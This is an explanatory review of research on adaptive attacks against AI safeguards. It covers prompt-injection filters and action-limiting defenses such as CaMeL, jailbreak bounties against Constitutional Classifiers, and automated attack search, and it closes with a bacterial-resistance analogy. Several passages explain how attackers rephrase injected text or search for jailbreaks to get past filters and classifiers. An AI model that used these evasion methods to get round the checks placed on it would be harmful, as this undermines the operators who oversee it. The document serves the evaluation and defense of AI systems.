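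According to the researchers, the defenses failed because all seven check whether text looks or behaves like a known injection, and an attacker can change how the text looks without changing its purpose. The researchers' own defense, RETA, trains the agent to reason about whether its next action serves the user's request. A simulated attacker supplies the training examples and earns extra reward for methods that earlier attacks haven't used. Each of six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against RETA. The result is promising, but it comes from the designers' own tests, and many of the image defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also passed adaptive tests by their designers.

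*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* reports that adaptive attacks on web-browsing agents had an average success rate of 92% across eleven defenses. The attacker shows the agent a harmless-looking pop-up whose button leads somewhere malicious. Against agents that can read a page's code as well as see it, the fixed version of the attack already averaged 81% across the same defenses, because most of them hardly stopped it. Adaptation made a large difference against one defense, SnapGuard, raising the success rate from 15.9% to 80.6%. Almost all of SnapGuard's alarms came from a check of the page's visual complexity, which the plain borders in the fixed attack's screenshots happened to trigger. Hendrycks and Gimpel's image detector had much the same problem with the black borders around handwritten digits.

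The same researchers then retrained another detector, WARD, on their fixed attack pages. It stopped every attack on those pages, but its false-alarm rate on similar harmless pop-ups rose from 1% to 77%. They do not report testing the retrained detector against new adaptive attacks.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had one language model attack another in 21 scenarios. The attacker read the defender's replies and could change its approach between rounds, while the defender treated each message as a new conversation. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first turn and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time within 15 rounds. This increase doesn't show how much the attacker learned from the replies. If each try had an independent 1% chance, at least one of 15 tries would succeed about 14% of the time without any learning. A control run with the replies hidden from the attacker, like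 the one by Bayoumi and colleagues, would help separate the effect of learning from that of repeated tries.

Averaging over the scenarios also hid large differences between the models. Overall, the attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% against GPT-5.4, but on one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Claude and 7% against GPT-5.4.

### When the adaptive attack does worse

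Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, gave their attacker much less to work with than Nasr and colleagues did. Their benchmark adapts each attack over six rounds. In each round, a language model reads the earlier attempts, proposes what kind of defense might be in place, and writes one new text. It has information about the general kinds of defense in published research, but not about which one it faces. The only feedback is how many times each text worked on a set of different user requests.

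This was enough to get past several defenses that had stopped the fixed attack. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 28.0% against PIGuard and from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, which uses a language model to remove injected instructions.

In one case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill that an attacker has altered. The fixed attack adds a message addressed to the agent, and PIGuard deletes most of it because it reads like a command. The adapted attack lists the attacker's account in the bill's payment details without using a command. PIGuard lets it through, and the agent pays the attacker. A filter has little basis for detecting this attack, because a genuine bill also states whom to pay.

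Attacks of this kind work best when the user leaves much of the task unspecified. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had specified the whole task. When the user named the action but left details, such as the amount, to a document, it succeeded in 31.1%. When the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, it succeeded in 54.2%, although there were only 24 such cases.

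In other cases the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one, so "adaptive" does not simply mean "stronger". With no defense, the fixed attack succeeded 58.6% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and the adaptive attack 52.4%. The gap was wider on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the rates were 50.4% and 34.7%.

Ma and colleagues give two reasons. First, when nothing blocks a blunt command, it is often the most effective attack, and the subtler wording that gets past a filter is less likely to make the agent obey. Second, the attacker could not fall back on the blunt command. The search started from existing attacks, including the fixed one, but had to return a new text even if none of the new ones was better, because Ma and colleagues wanted to measure what new attacks could add. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked best, so the higher of the two rates is the better guide to the danger, though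 the true danger could be greater.

Extra information also made this attacker worse. When Ma and colleagues told it why each attempt had failed and gave it PIGuard's internal scores, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The attacker concentrated on getting past the filter, and its texts became less effective at directing the agent. But with MELON, knowing more about the design had raised success from 76% to 95%. An ideal attacker could ignore unhelpful information, but real attackers, human or automated, can be misled by it. A test that gives the attacker full knowledge may therefore still underestimate the danger if the attacker uses that knowledge badly.

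The small budget also makes low success rates hard to interpret. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the adaptive attack never succeeded more than 1.8% of the time, with or without a defense. The model may be very resistant, or six rounds may be too few. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded in 75% of cases against GPT-5 Mini, on which the fixed attack never worked. PIGuard let through 28.0% of attacks in AutoDojo but 49% to 71% in Nasr and colleagues' tests. In those tests, the attacker could make up to 800 queries and saw the filter's confidence score. The two studies used different models, so the attacker's resources explain only part of the difference.

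### Design knowledge without feedback

An attacker can also adapt without querying the target. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, the October 2026 study of membership inference mentioned earlier, gives an example from privacy. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens before a language model processes it, learns its vocabulary from a collection of text. A string gets its own token only if it is common enough in that collection. If a rare name has its own token, and one website uses that name constantly, the website was probably in the collection.

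The obvious defense is to delete such telltale tokens from the published vocabulary, but this makes the tokenizer break the website's text into more, smaller pieces. The adaptive attacker measured this fragmentation to reach its score of 0.694, where 0.5 is guessing. It used only the published vocabulary and practice tokenizers trained in the same way, so knowing the design was enough to carry out the attack.

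Other defenses failed for different reasons. Shuffling the order in which the tokenizer builds its tokens left the adaptive score at about 0.71, because the order carried little of the information. Deleting every token below a minimum count lowered the original attack's score to 0.609, but an adaptive attack scored 0.761. A much higher minimum lowered the adaptive score to 0.591 but removed about 115,000 tokens. The study covers only one type of tokenizer and one collection of websites, and it doesn't test adding noise to the counts while the tokenizer is learning, which might protect the data better.

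### Limiting what a deceived model can do

The main response to these results is to assume that some attacks will succeed against the model and to limit what it can do afterward. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the solution to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form on a website. Programmers solved that problem by setting the structure of each database query before inserting the input, so that the database wouldn't run the input as a command, rather than by getting better at recognizing malicious input. Language models receive instructions and data in one stream of text, so ordinary code outside the model has to enforce the boundary between the two.

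CaMeL, a defense from 2025, uses two language models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads the untrusted material and extracts the information the program needs, but can't use any tools. Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to a colleague whose address is in meeting notes. An instruction hidden in the notes can't add a step such as deleting files, because the first model wrote the program without access to the notes. The attacker could still replace the address, so CaMeL also tracks where each value came from and checks it against rules before every action.

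Other systems enforce similar limits. FIDES labels data by how trustworthy and confidential it is, and checks the labels before the agent acts. In Progent, a language model turns the user's request into rules about which tools the agent may use and how, and ordinary code enforces them. ROPE blocks a sensitive action if an important detail, such as the recipient of a payment, came from untrusted material rather than from the user.

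Like the approach in cryptography, this one doesn't depend on guessing the attacker's strategy. If the rules forbid an action, it makes no difference how persuasive the attacker's text is.

Nasr and colleagues did not test defenses such as CaMeL, which five of them had helped build. In these defenses, the agent makes its plan before it reads the attacker's text, so they reasoned that the attack was bound to fail in most of their cases. Ma and colleagues tested four such defenses, including DRIFT, which plans the agent's actions in advance but also uses a language model to judge departures from the plan. Their results for GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo show how the four compare with PIGuard.

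| Defense | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

Adaptation helped little or not at all against CaMeL, ROPE and Progent. On the other four models, the adaptive attack succeeded at most 1.8% of the time against CaMeL. Adaptation more than doubled the attack's success rate against DRIFT, probably because the judging model can be deceived like any other model. Some of the same researchers designed both ROPE and AutoDojo, so an independent test of ROPE would be useful.

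CaMeL was the most secure of these defenses, but it also reduced task completion the most. In Ma and colleagues' tests, every model's completion rate fell by at least 24 percentage points with CaMeL. Its designers had reported a much smaller drop with OpenAI's o3, a stronger model, which completed 84% of AgentDojo tasks without CaMeL and 77% with it.

Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds this type of defense, tried a different adaptive attack on Progent, aimed at the language model that writes the rules and can relax them while the agent works. Their text presented the harmful action as a routine, already approved step. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without a defense, 4.2% with Progent under the fixed attack, and 2.6% with Progent under the adaptive one. The researchers warn that the last result may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong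 defense. The reassuring wording probably made the agent less likely to obey, the same trade-off Ma and colleagues' attacker faced with PIGuard.

The evidence for these defenses is therefore encouraging, but nobody has tested them as hard as Nasr and colleagues tested the other kinds. One attack had six rounds per target and little feedback, and the other was a single text written by hand. Narisetty and colleagues call for tests with far more computation, and for attacks that reach their goal using only actions the rules allow. They also note that CaMeL's designers found two side channels, through which the agent's permitted behavior can reveal private data, as error messages and response times did in Bleichenbacher's attack.

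Strict limits also suit some tasks better than others. If a user asks an agent to read an email and add any meeting it proposes to a calendar, untrusted text has to influence the action. CaMeL asks the user for approval in such cases, but an attacker can try to deceive the user too, and people who see many such requests may stop reading them. Ma and colleagues repeated part of their study on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. The two models completed 47% and 37% of these tasks without a defense, 43% and 25% with ROPE, and fewer than 7% with Progent. Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL on AgentDyn because it needs detailed rules for each setting, and they cite an earlier study in which it completed no tasks.

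Limits on actions also don't prevent an attacker from corrupting what the model writes, for example by making it give the user a misleading summary. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) treats the two problems separately. Ordinary code decides which actions the system may take, using only trusted input, and Shkolnikov proves that untrusted text can't change that decision. The defense for the written answer is tested experimentally, without a proof. The system first has the model reduce untrusted material to plain statements of fact, then labels each piece by how far to trust it. On one open model, this raised the share of new attacks that failed to corrupt the answer from 27% to 94%. Under adaptive attack, the share was 87%.

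## How strong an attacker a test should assume

Attackers with hundreds of tries, and sometimes the defense's own code, have beaten most of the defenses that researchers have tested in this way. Few real attackers work like that, so a defender could object that these tests measure a danger that hardly exists. The case for adaptive testing rests on three premises:

- Attackers act after the defender has deployed the defense.
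- They can learn how it works, or probe it to see what gets through.
- Some of them will pay for the effort of building a new attack.

If all three premises hold, the defense will eventually face an attack that isn't in any existing collection. Athalye and colleagues therefore ask that a defense withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. But each premise holds better in some settings than in others, so the attacker a test should assume depends on what the defense protects and who can reach it.

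### Attackers who reuse old methods

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) question whether real attackers' methods resemble those of researchers. Their evidence includes 100 phishing pages that evaded detection and the entries to a 2021 anti-phishing contest. They couldn't identify a real attacker who had used gradients, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023).

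*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the same objection to programs that watch network traffic for break-ins. Intruders can't see inside such a program, and it isn't built for outsiders to query. They also can't alter their traffic freely, because the properties the program measures depend on one another. According to the paper, the most practical attacks are simple changes made blindly and without queries. It also finds that most defenses against gradient attacks take a lot of resources and give little benefit. *SpacePhish* argues in economic terms that attackers try to evade a detector only if it pays, so a defense should raise their costs.

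This is good evidence about gradients, but attackers can search in other ways. A criminal who keeps editing a phishing page until it gets through is an adaptive attacker, even without calculating anything. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) replies similarly to the objection, arguing that an attacker could run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best one. In the prompt-injection contest described earlier, people beat all 40 challenges by writing text. The lack of recorded cases is also weaker evidence than it looks, because successful evasions are the attacks least likely to appear in a defender's records.

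The economic point is harder to answer. Roughly speaking, building a new attack is worthwhile only if

(gain in the chance of success) × (value of success) > (cost of building the attack).

Spammers often find it cheaper to send an old message to more people than to write a new one that evades a filter. Someone who wants instructions for a chemical weapon, or access to one particular bank, can't switch to an easier target as easily and may value success far more. A test that assumes attackers make little effort may be fine for a spam filter, but it would be reckless to rely on one for a filter that guards weapons information.

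### Withholding knowledge and feedback

Operators can withhold information from attackers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, left some details out of its paper on the classifiers discussed below, to protect the system. This helps somewhat, but in the test of MELON, secrecy would have stopped only about one attack in five.

Limiting feedback can work better when the attacker can't easily tell a good result from a bad one. A thief who redirects a payment knows at once whether the money arrived, but someone who gets a chatbot to describe how to make a nerve agent can't be sure the description is correct without following it, which is slow and dangerous. A test that grades each answer for the attacker is therefore harder on the defense than a real attack would be.

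An operator can also ban accounts. Take the filter from the opening section, which stops 95% of attempts. If the operator closes an account after three blocked attempts, each account gives the attacker a chance of

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%,

so a break takes about seven accounts on average. The ban has turned a question about tries into a question about the price of accounts. If a new account needs only an email address, the ban achieves little, but if it needs a verified identity, seven accounts may be more than most attackers can get.

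None of these measures works against an attacker who can practice on a copy of the defense, as attackers can with open models and software that runs on the customer's own computer. Practicing on a similar system may also be enough, as the transferred attacks on image classifiers demonstrated.

### Defenses that change

A defender can change a defense after an attacker has adapted to it. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical* argues that evasion is especially impractical against intrusion detectors that change over time. If an attacker spends a week learning such a detector's limits, those limits may have changed by the end of the week.

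*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense for language-model agents that updates after every failure without changing the model itself. A judge, which is another call to the same language model, reads each finished session. If the agent did something harmful, the system writes a rule for what to check and how to respond next time. Before each new task, the system looks up the most relevant rules and adds them to the agent's instructions.

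The researchers compared it with four existing defenses. Two of these, Llama Guard 3 and SafeHarbor, were built to stop jailbreaks. Llama Guard 3 classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and SafeHarbor retrieves safety rules from a memory. The table shows attack success rates for those two and the new defense when attackers asked for harmful things from an agent based on DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model. The last two columns are for automated attackers that revise their prompts after seeing the defended agent's responses.

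| Defense | Direct requests | Attacks written in advance | AutoDAN-Turbo (adaptive) | X-Teaming (adaptive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 25.6% | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2.8% | 8.2% | 97.9% | 39.9% |
| SafeHarbor | 15.0% | 9.6% | 93.4% | 35.2% |
| Self-Evolving Defense | 0.9% | 3.1% | 17.8% | 7.8% |

The new defense did far better than the others under adaptive attack, though its advantage was smaller on models that were harder to attack even without a defense. On Kimi K3, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 19.4% of the time with no defense, 12.2% with SafeHarbor and 10.4% with the new defense.

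Updating has limits. The defense learns only from harm that the judge notices, and at least one attack has to succeed before there is anything to learn. An attacker who knows that the defense learns can also try to corrupt what it learns, and Le and colleagues cite earlier work in which planted experiences compromised agents of this type. Patching may also have to continue for years, as it did against Bleichenbacher's attack. But the old encryption format was built into software all over the world, while a company that runs its model on its own servers can patch it in one place.

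So an operator who can watch for attacks and respond quickly may be safe with a defense that would eventually fail if it were never updated. But a test of a fixed version of the defense can't confirm this, because the operator's safety depends on the whole operation, including the staff who respond. The tester would have to let both the attacker and the defender keep adapting.

### What a fixed test can establish

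A fixed test can prove that a defense fails, but not that it works. If old attacks get through, nobody needs to build a new attack to show the failure. A fixed test also takes little effort to run and is repeatable, so it is useful for checking that an update hasn't reintroduced an old vulnerability. If the recorded attacks resemble those sent by attackers who put in little effort, the test can also estimate how many of those attacks the defense will stop.

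A fixed test is less reliable for choosing between defenses. In Le and colleagues' results, Llama Guard 3 beat SafeHarbor on direct requests and on attacks written in advance, but did worse against both adaptive attackers. A buyer who relied on the fixed tests would have picked the defense that was weaker against adaptive attacks. The gap under adaptive attack was small and both defenses did badly, so the buyer might have done better to choose neither.

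### Why failed attacks can't prove security

A defense is secure only if it withstands every attack its threat model allows, including attacks nobody has thought of. Testers therefore can't prove that a defense is secure by showing that attacks fail, however many they try, although one successful attack is enough to show that it isn't.

Failures support a weaker claim. If n independent attempts each have a chance p of success, the probability that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 failures, a tester can therefore be fairly confident that attempts of that kind succeed less than once in a thousand tries. But the next attacker may try a different kind of attack, which the calculation doesn't cover. For example, the randomized detector that Carlini and Wagner tested caught most of their first adaptive attacks and almost none of their second.

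Locksmiths and safe makers have long made a more modest claim, stating how long a break-in takes with given tools. Testers can do the same for AI defenses by reporting how much effort skilled attackers put in and what they achieved. The best-documented example is the testing of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

### Thousands of hours against one defense

Constitutional Classifiers are programs that monitor conversations with a language model and end a conversation if it turns to forbidden subjects, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of what is and isn't allowed. A language model uses the list to write many harmless and harmful examples, and the developers train the classifiers on them.

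In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which reliably get detailed, harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a subject. They reasoned that a novice who wants to build a weapon needs help with many steps and can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. A universal jailbreak would effectively remove the safeguards for this person, but a trick that works on one question in ten wouldn't be much use.

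Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The testers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. The researchers estimated from usage logs that the testers spent about 4,720 hours, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but the tester had benefited from a software error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged the output.

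The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. An improved version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, and in an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the company then opened a guarded model to the public for a week, challenging people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The company paid out $55,000.

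The two results are less contradictory than they look. If universal jailbreaks appeared at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, a 4,720-hour test would still find none about 28% of the time. The demo was also easier in some ways. Participants got automatic feedback on whether each answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, Anthropic could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them.

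Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal. He thought a method that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. The results partly support him. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, the best tester in the original program still got answers to six of the ten questions. Whether six answers are dangerous depends on whether the attacker can get the other four elsewhere.

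### Counting vulnerabilities in four versions

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) use a measure that counts some partial successes. They record a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack gets answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. A universal jailbreak has to get answers to all eight. The table compares four versions of the defense. The refusal rate is the share of ordinary traffic that the classifiers blocked, and the amount of computation is relative to the oldest version.

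| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks | Refusal rate | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Question and answer checked together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cheap check first, costly check if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 | 0.036% | 28% |
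| As above, using the model's internal signals | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The fall in cost and refusals is large and clear. The fall in vulnerabilities is less certain because the counts are small. At the oldest version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding no more than one. The researchers also changed the questions and the rewards between versions, so the comparison is rough.

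Time is the other measure. The four universal jailbreaks of the oldest version took 27 hours on average to find, and the one against the next version took 100. Testers spent about 1,736 hours in total on the newest version, and the person who found its only high-risk vulnerability needed 30 of those hours. An attacker who doesn't know in advance which approach will work should expect to spend closer to 1,736 hours than 30.

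How useful the model's answers are to the attacker also matters. A jailbreak can make the model less capable, because answering in a disguised form is harder than answering plainly. Two attacks on the oldest version lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74%, one to 49% and the other to 32%. Cunningham and colleagues find little reassurance in this, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find one that reduces the model's capability less.

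A jailbreak also only has to be found once. After someone posts it online, others can copy it in a minute, so the 30 or 100 hours needed to find it no longer protect anyone. A claim about how much effort a break takes is therefore incomplete without an account of how soon the operator would notice the break and close it.

### What "universal" meant in June 2026

The difference between a universal jailbreak and a narrow one became a matter of government policy in the summer of 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was released to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners.

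Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut both off for everyone. In *The week that changed AI*, Nolan (2026) traces the events to a phone call from Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* said that testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which it defined as a method that unblocks a wide range of hacking abilities. It also said that perfect resistance was probably impossible for any company at present, that narrow jailbreaks existed for every safeguard in the industry, and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. The company had aimed to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very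 expensive, and to catch the rest by monitoring, for which it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days.

The Amazon finding didn't contradict any of this. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including some from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. As a safety margin, it had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and in its view the bypass only let through requests of that kind. This is the company's account of a failure in its own product, though it says government testers agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

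Still, "no universal jailbreak" was a less reassuring claim for hacking than it had been for weapons. A novice building a chemical weapon needs many correct answers, so the range of questions a jailbreak works on is a fair measure of its danger. An intruder may need only one serious flaw in one widely used program, which a narrow jailbreak could provide. The government was responding to a single bypass, and the lack of a universal jailbreak couldn't show whether that bypass was dangerous. Anthropic's evidence that other models could do the same things is relevant to that question.

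A draft scale that Anthropic published in July takes account of this. It rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 on four criteria: how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. Reviewers can raise the rating if a narrow jailbreak produces one very severe result. Ratings also depend on the date. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, would have rated as serious in December 2021. Today it would rate 0, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

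*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the government lifted its controls on June 30 after a Commerce Department review. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but raised more false alarms in ordinary programming. The 99% figure comes from a fixed test. It measures how well the classifier stops that technique, not how much someone would have to change the technique to get through again.

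The safeguards soon became less restrictive. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced in August that about 85% fewer biology questions would make the system switch to a less capable model. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. These changes may well be improvements, since many of the blocked requests were harmless. But the hours testers spent on the June version are only indirect evidence about the later versions.

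### Automating the attacker

All this effort is measured in hours of human work, which seemed a natural unit in 2020. Tramèr and colleagues mainly argued in their study that year that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defense needs an attack tuned to it.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how far this was still true. They gave language-model agents the paper and code for an image defense and asked for a program that would produce adversarial examples against it. The collection had 51 implementations of defenses from real research projects and 24 that teachers had rewritten as simple exercises. The best agent on the real defenses had a success rate of 21%. Another, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a success rate of 75% on the exercises but only 13% on the real defenses. The agents seem to have struggled with messy research code as much as with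 the attack itself, and giving them the published attack on a defense didn't help much. Those models are now far behind the best available, so the 21% is better treated as an early baseline than as a limit.

A year later, *Claudini* (2026) gave agents a different task, inventing better general methods of attack. An agent received 33 existing methods and their results, proposed a new one, tested it within a fixed computing budget, and used the outcome to plan the next. After about 100 rounds without human help, the best new method got past a safety filter from OpenAI on 80% of harmful requests that had not been used to develop it. The best existing method succeeded on 48%. Against the larger version of MetaSecAlign, one of the prompt-injection defenses described earlier, an agent's method worked every time, compared with 82% for the best existing method after careful tuning. The agent had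 developed this method using only unrelated models.

The agents mostly recombined and adjusted known ideas, and they did much worse without the library of earlier methods. They also had full access to the models' internals, which attackers of a commercial service don't get. So *Claudini* doesn't prove that an agent can analyze an unfamiliar defense and find its weak point, which Tramèr and colleagues thought couldn't be automated. But it does mean that much of the laborious work no longer needs a specialist. The two automated attackers in Le and colleagues' tests are more relevant to attackers who can only send queries. Both revised their own prompts based on the target's responses, and Llama Guard 3 had almost no effect against one of them.

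When adaptation gets cheaper, more attackers have a reason to pay for it. Suppose that a new attack takes a specialist 30 hours at $100 an hour. Anyone who expects to gain less than $3,000 from it will stick to old methods, which is the behavior that Apruzzese and colleagues observed. If an agent can do the same work for $50, many of these people have a reason to adapt, even though their motives and skills haven't changed. Records from when adaptation was expensive are therefore a poor guide to how attackers will behave once it is cheap.

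Some obstacles to an attacker won't shrink as quickly. An agent that sends thousands of queries still needs accounts, and it gives a monitoring team more to notice. It also can't easily check whether a recipe for a nerve agent works. Operators who depend on their systems being hard to break would do better to rely on these obstacles than on the tedium of writing prompts.

Testers can use the same tools, and *Claudini* proposes an automated search of this kind as the minimum for any evaluation. Cunningham and colleagues' results suggest why human testing time alone isn't enough. Participants in the bounty program made 569,000 attempts on the third version of the classifiers and found no universal jailbreak, but experts outside the program found some with considerable effort and the help of automated tools.

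## Evolved resistance as a response without foresight

Bacteria, insects and tumor cells also get past defenses, without anyone directing them. A drug that kills almost every bacterium in an infection can stop working within days, because the few survivors multiply and their descendants are resistant too. It looks as if an attacker had studied the drug. Whether such a population counts as adaptive depends on how the resistance arises, and until 1943 biologists couldn't tell whether bacteria developed it in response to an attack or already had it.

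### The fluctuation test

Adding enough of a bacteria-infecting virus to a cloudy bacterial culture clears the liquid as the bacteria die, but it often turns cloudy again within hours or days as resistant bacteria grow. Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, compared two explanations. The first was acquired immunity, in which every bacterium has the same small chance of surviving an attack, and survivors pass their immunity on. The second was mutation, in which random inherited changes make a few bacteria resistant while the culture is still growing, before the virus arrives, and the virus only removes the rest.

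The survivors' descendants are resistant under either explanation, so examining them can't settle the question. But the two explanations imply different amounts of variation in the number of survivors between identical cultures. If each bacterium has the same small chance of surviving, the counts should vary only through random sampling, with a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) about equal to the mean. If resistance comes from earlier mutations, the count depends on when they happened. A mutation in the last generation leaves one resistant bacterium, while a mutation ten generations earlier leaves 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Early mutations are rare because a young culture contains few bacteria, so most cultures should have few survivors and an occasional one should have a huge number.

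Luria grew separate cultures, each from at most a few hundred bacteria, then spread samples on plates covered with virus and counted the resistant colonies. To check the method, he first took ten samples from a single culture. In one such check, the mean was 16.7 colonies and the variance was 15, as expected from sampling alone. Samples from 20 separate cultures varied far more, with a mean of 11.35 and a variance of 694. Eleven of them had no resistant colonies, while three had 35, 64 and 107.

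Acquired immunity can't explain these numbers. With a mean of 11.35 survivors per sample, it would leave a sample empty with probability e^(−11.35), or about 1 in 85,000, yet 11 of the 20 samples were empty. The empty samples also limit how much resistance the virus could have caused in addition to earlier mutations. If contact with the virus had created an average of x resistant colonies per sample, at most a fraction e^(−x) of the samples would be expected to be empty. Since 11 of 20 were empty, x is at most about 0.6.

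The same formula gives the mutation rate. In another experiment, 29 of 87 cultures had no resistant bacteria. If the average number of mutations per culture is m, then e^(−m) = 1/3, so m is about 1.1. Each culture had grown to 240 million bacteria, so there was about one mutation to resistance for every 220 million bacteria produced.

In most experiments, the counts varied even more than the theory predicted. Luria and Delbrück attributed this to an excess of early mutations. They claimed proof only for the bacterium and virus they had studied.

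### Resistance without exposure

The fluctuation test gives statistical evidence of when mutations occur. Lederberg and Lederberg (1952) showed the timing directly in *Replica Plating and Indirect Selection of Bacterial Mutants*. They let bacteria grow into a continuous film on a plate without virus, pressed the plate against velvet, and used the velvet to stamp the bacteria onto several virus-coated plates in their original positions.

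In several experiments, at least half of the resistant colonies, and often nearly all, appeared in the same places from one copy to the next. If contact with the virus had created resistance, the colonies would have appeared in random places on each copy. Families of resistant bacteria must therefore already have been growing at the matching places on the original plate.

The copies also showed where the resistant bacteria were on the original plate, which had never touched the virus. The Lederbergs took bacteria from a matching spot, grew them in broth and repeated the process. Each round raised the share of resistant bacteria about a hundredfold, and after about four rounds they had a pure resistant culture whose ancestors had never been exposed to the virus. They did this twice and let both cultures grow for another 100 generations without the virus. All 1,333 colonies they then tested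 were resistant. The method also worked for resistance to the antibiotic streptomycin.

### How selection follows the drug

A single mutation is rarely enough for bacteria to survive a very high dose of an antibiotic. Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016), in *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, filmed bacteria accumulating several mutations on a plate 120 cm long and 60 cm wide. They divided the plate into strips. The outer strips had no drug, and toward the middle the dose of trimethoprim rose to 3, 30, 300 and finally 3,000 times the amount that stops ordinary *E. coli* from growing.

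Bacteria placed in the outer strips spread until they reached a dose that stopped them. Eventually a mutant that could grow in the next strip appeared at the border. Its descendants spread across that strip and stopped at the next border, where the process repeated. After 10 days the bacteria had covered the strip with the highest dose, and samples from it could withstand 10,000 times as much trimethoprim as their ancestors. With another antibiotic, ciprofloxacin, this took 12 days and resistance rose 100,000-fold. *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance* reports a similar experiment with ampicillin, in which bacteria reached the highest dose within nine days.

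The intermediate doses made this possible. When Baym and colleagues put the highest dose right next to the drug-free strip, the bacteria never got across. Suppose that surviving the highest dose takes two mutations, each of which occurs in one bacterium in 100 million. Only one in 10¹⁶ will have both, so a population of 10 billion would almost certainly have none. But it would have about 100 bacteria with the first mutation. If these can grow to 10 billion in a strip with a moderate dose, about 100 of their descendants will have the second mutation too.

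The population's resistance rises with the dose, although no individual bacterium adjusts to the drug. The drug changes which bacteria leave descendants, and later mutations accumulate in the surviving lineages.

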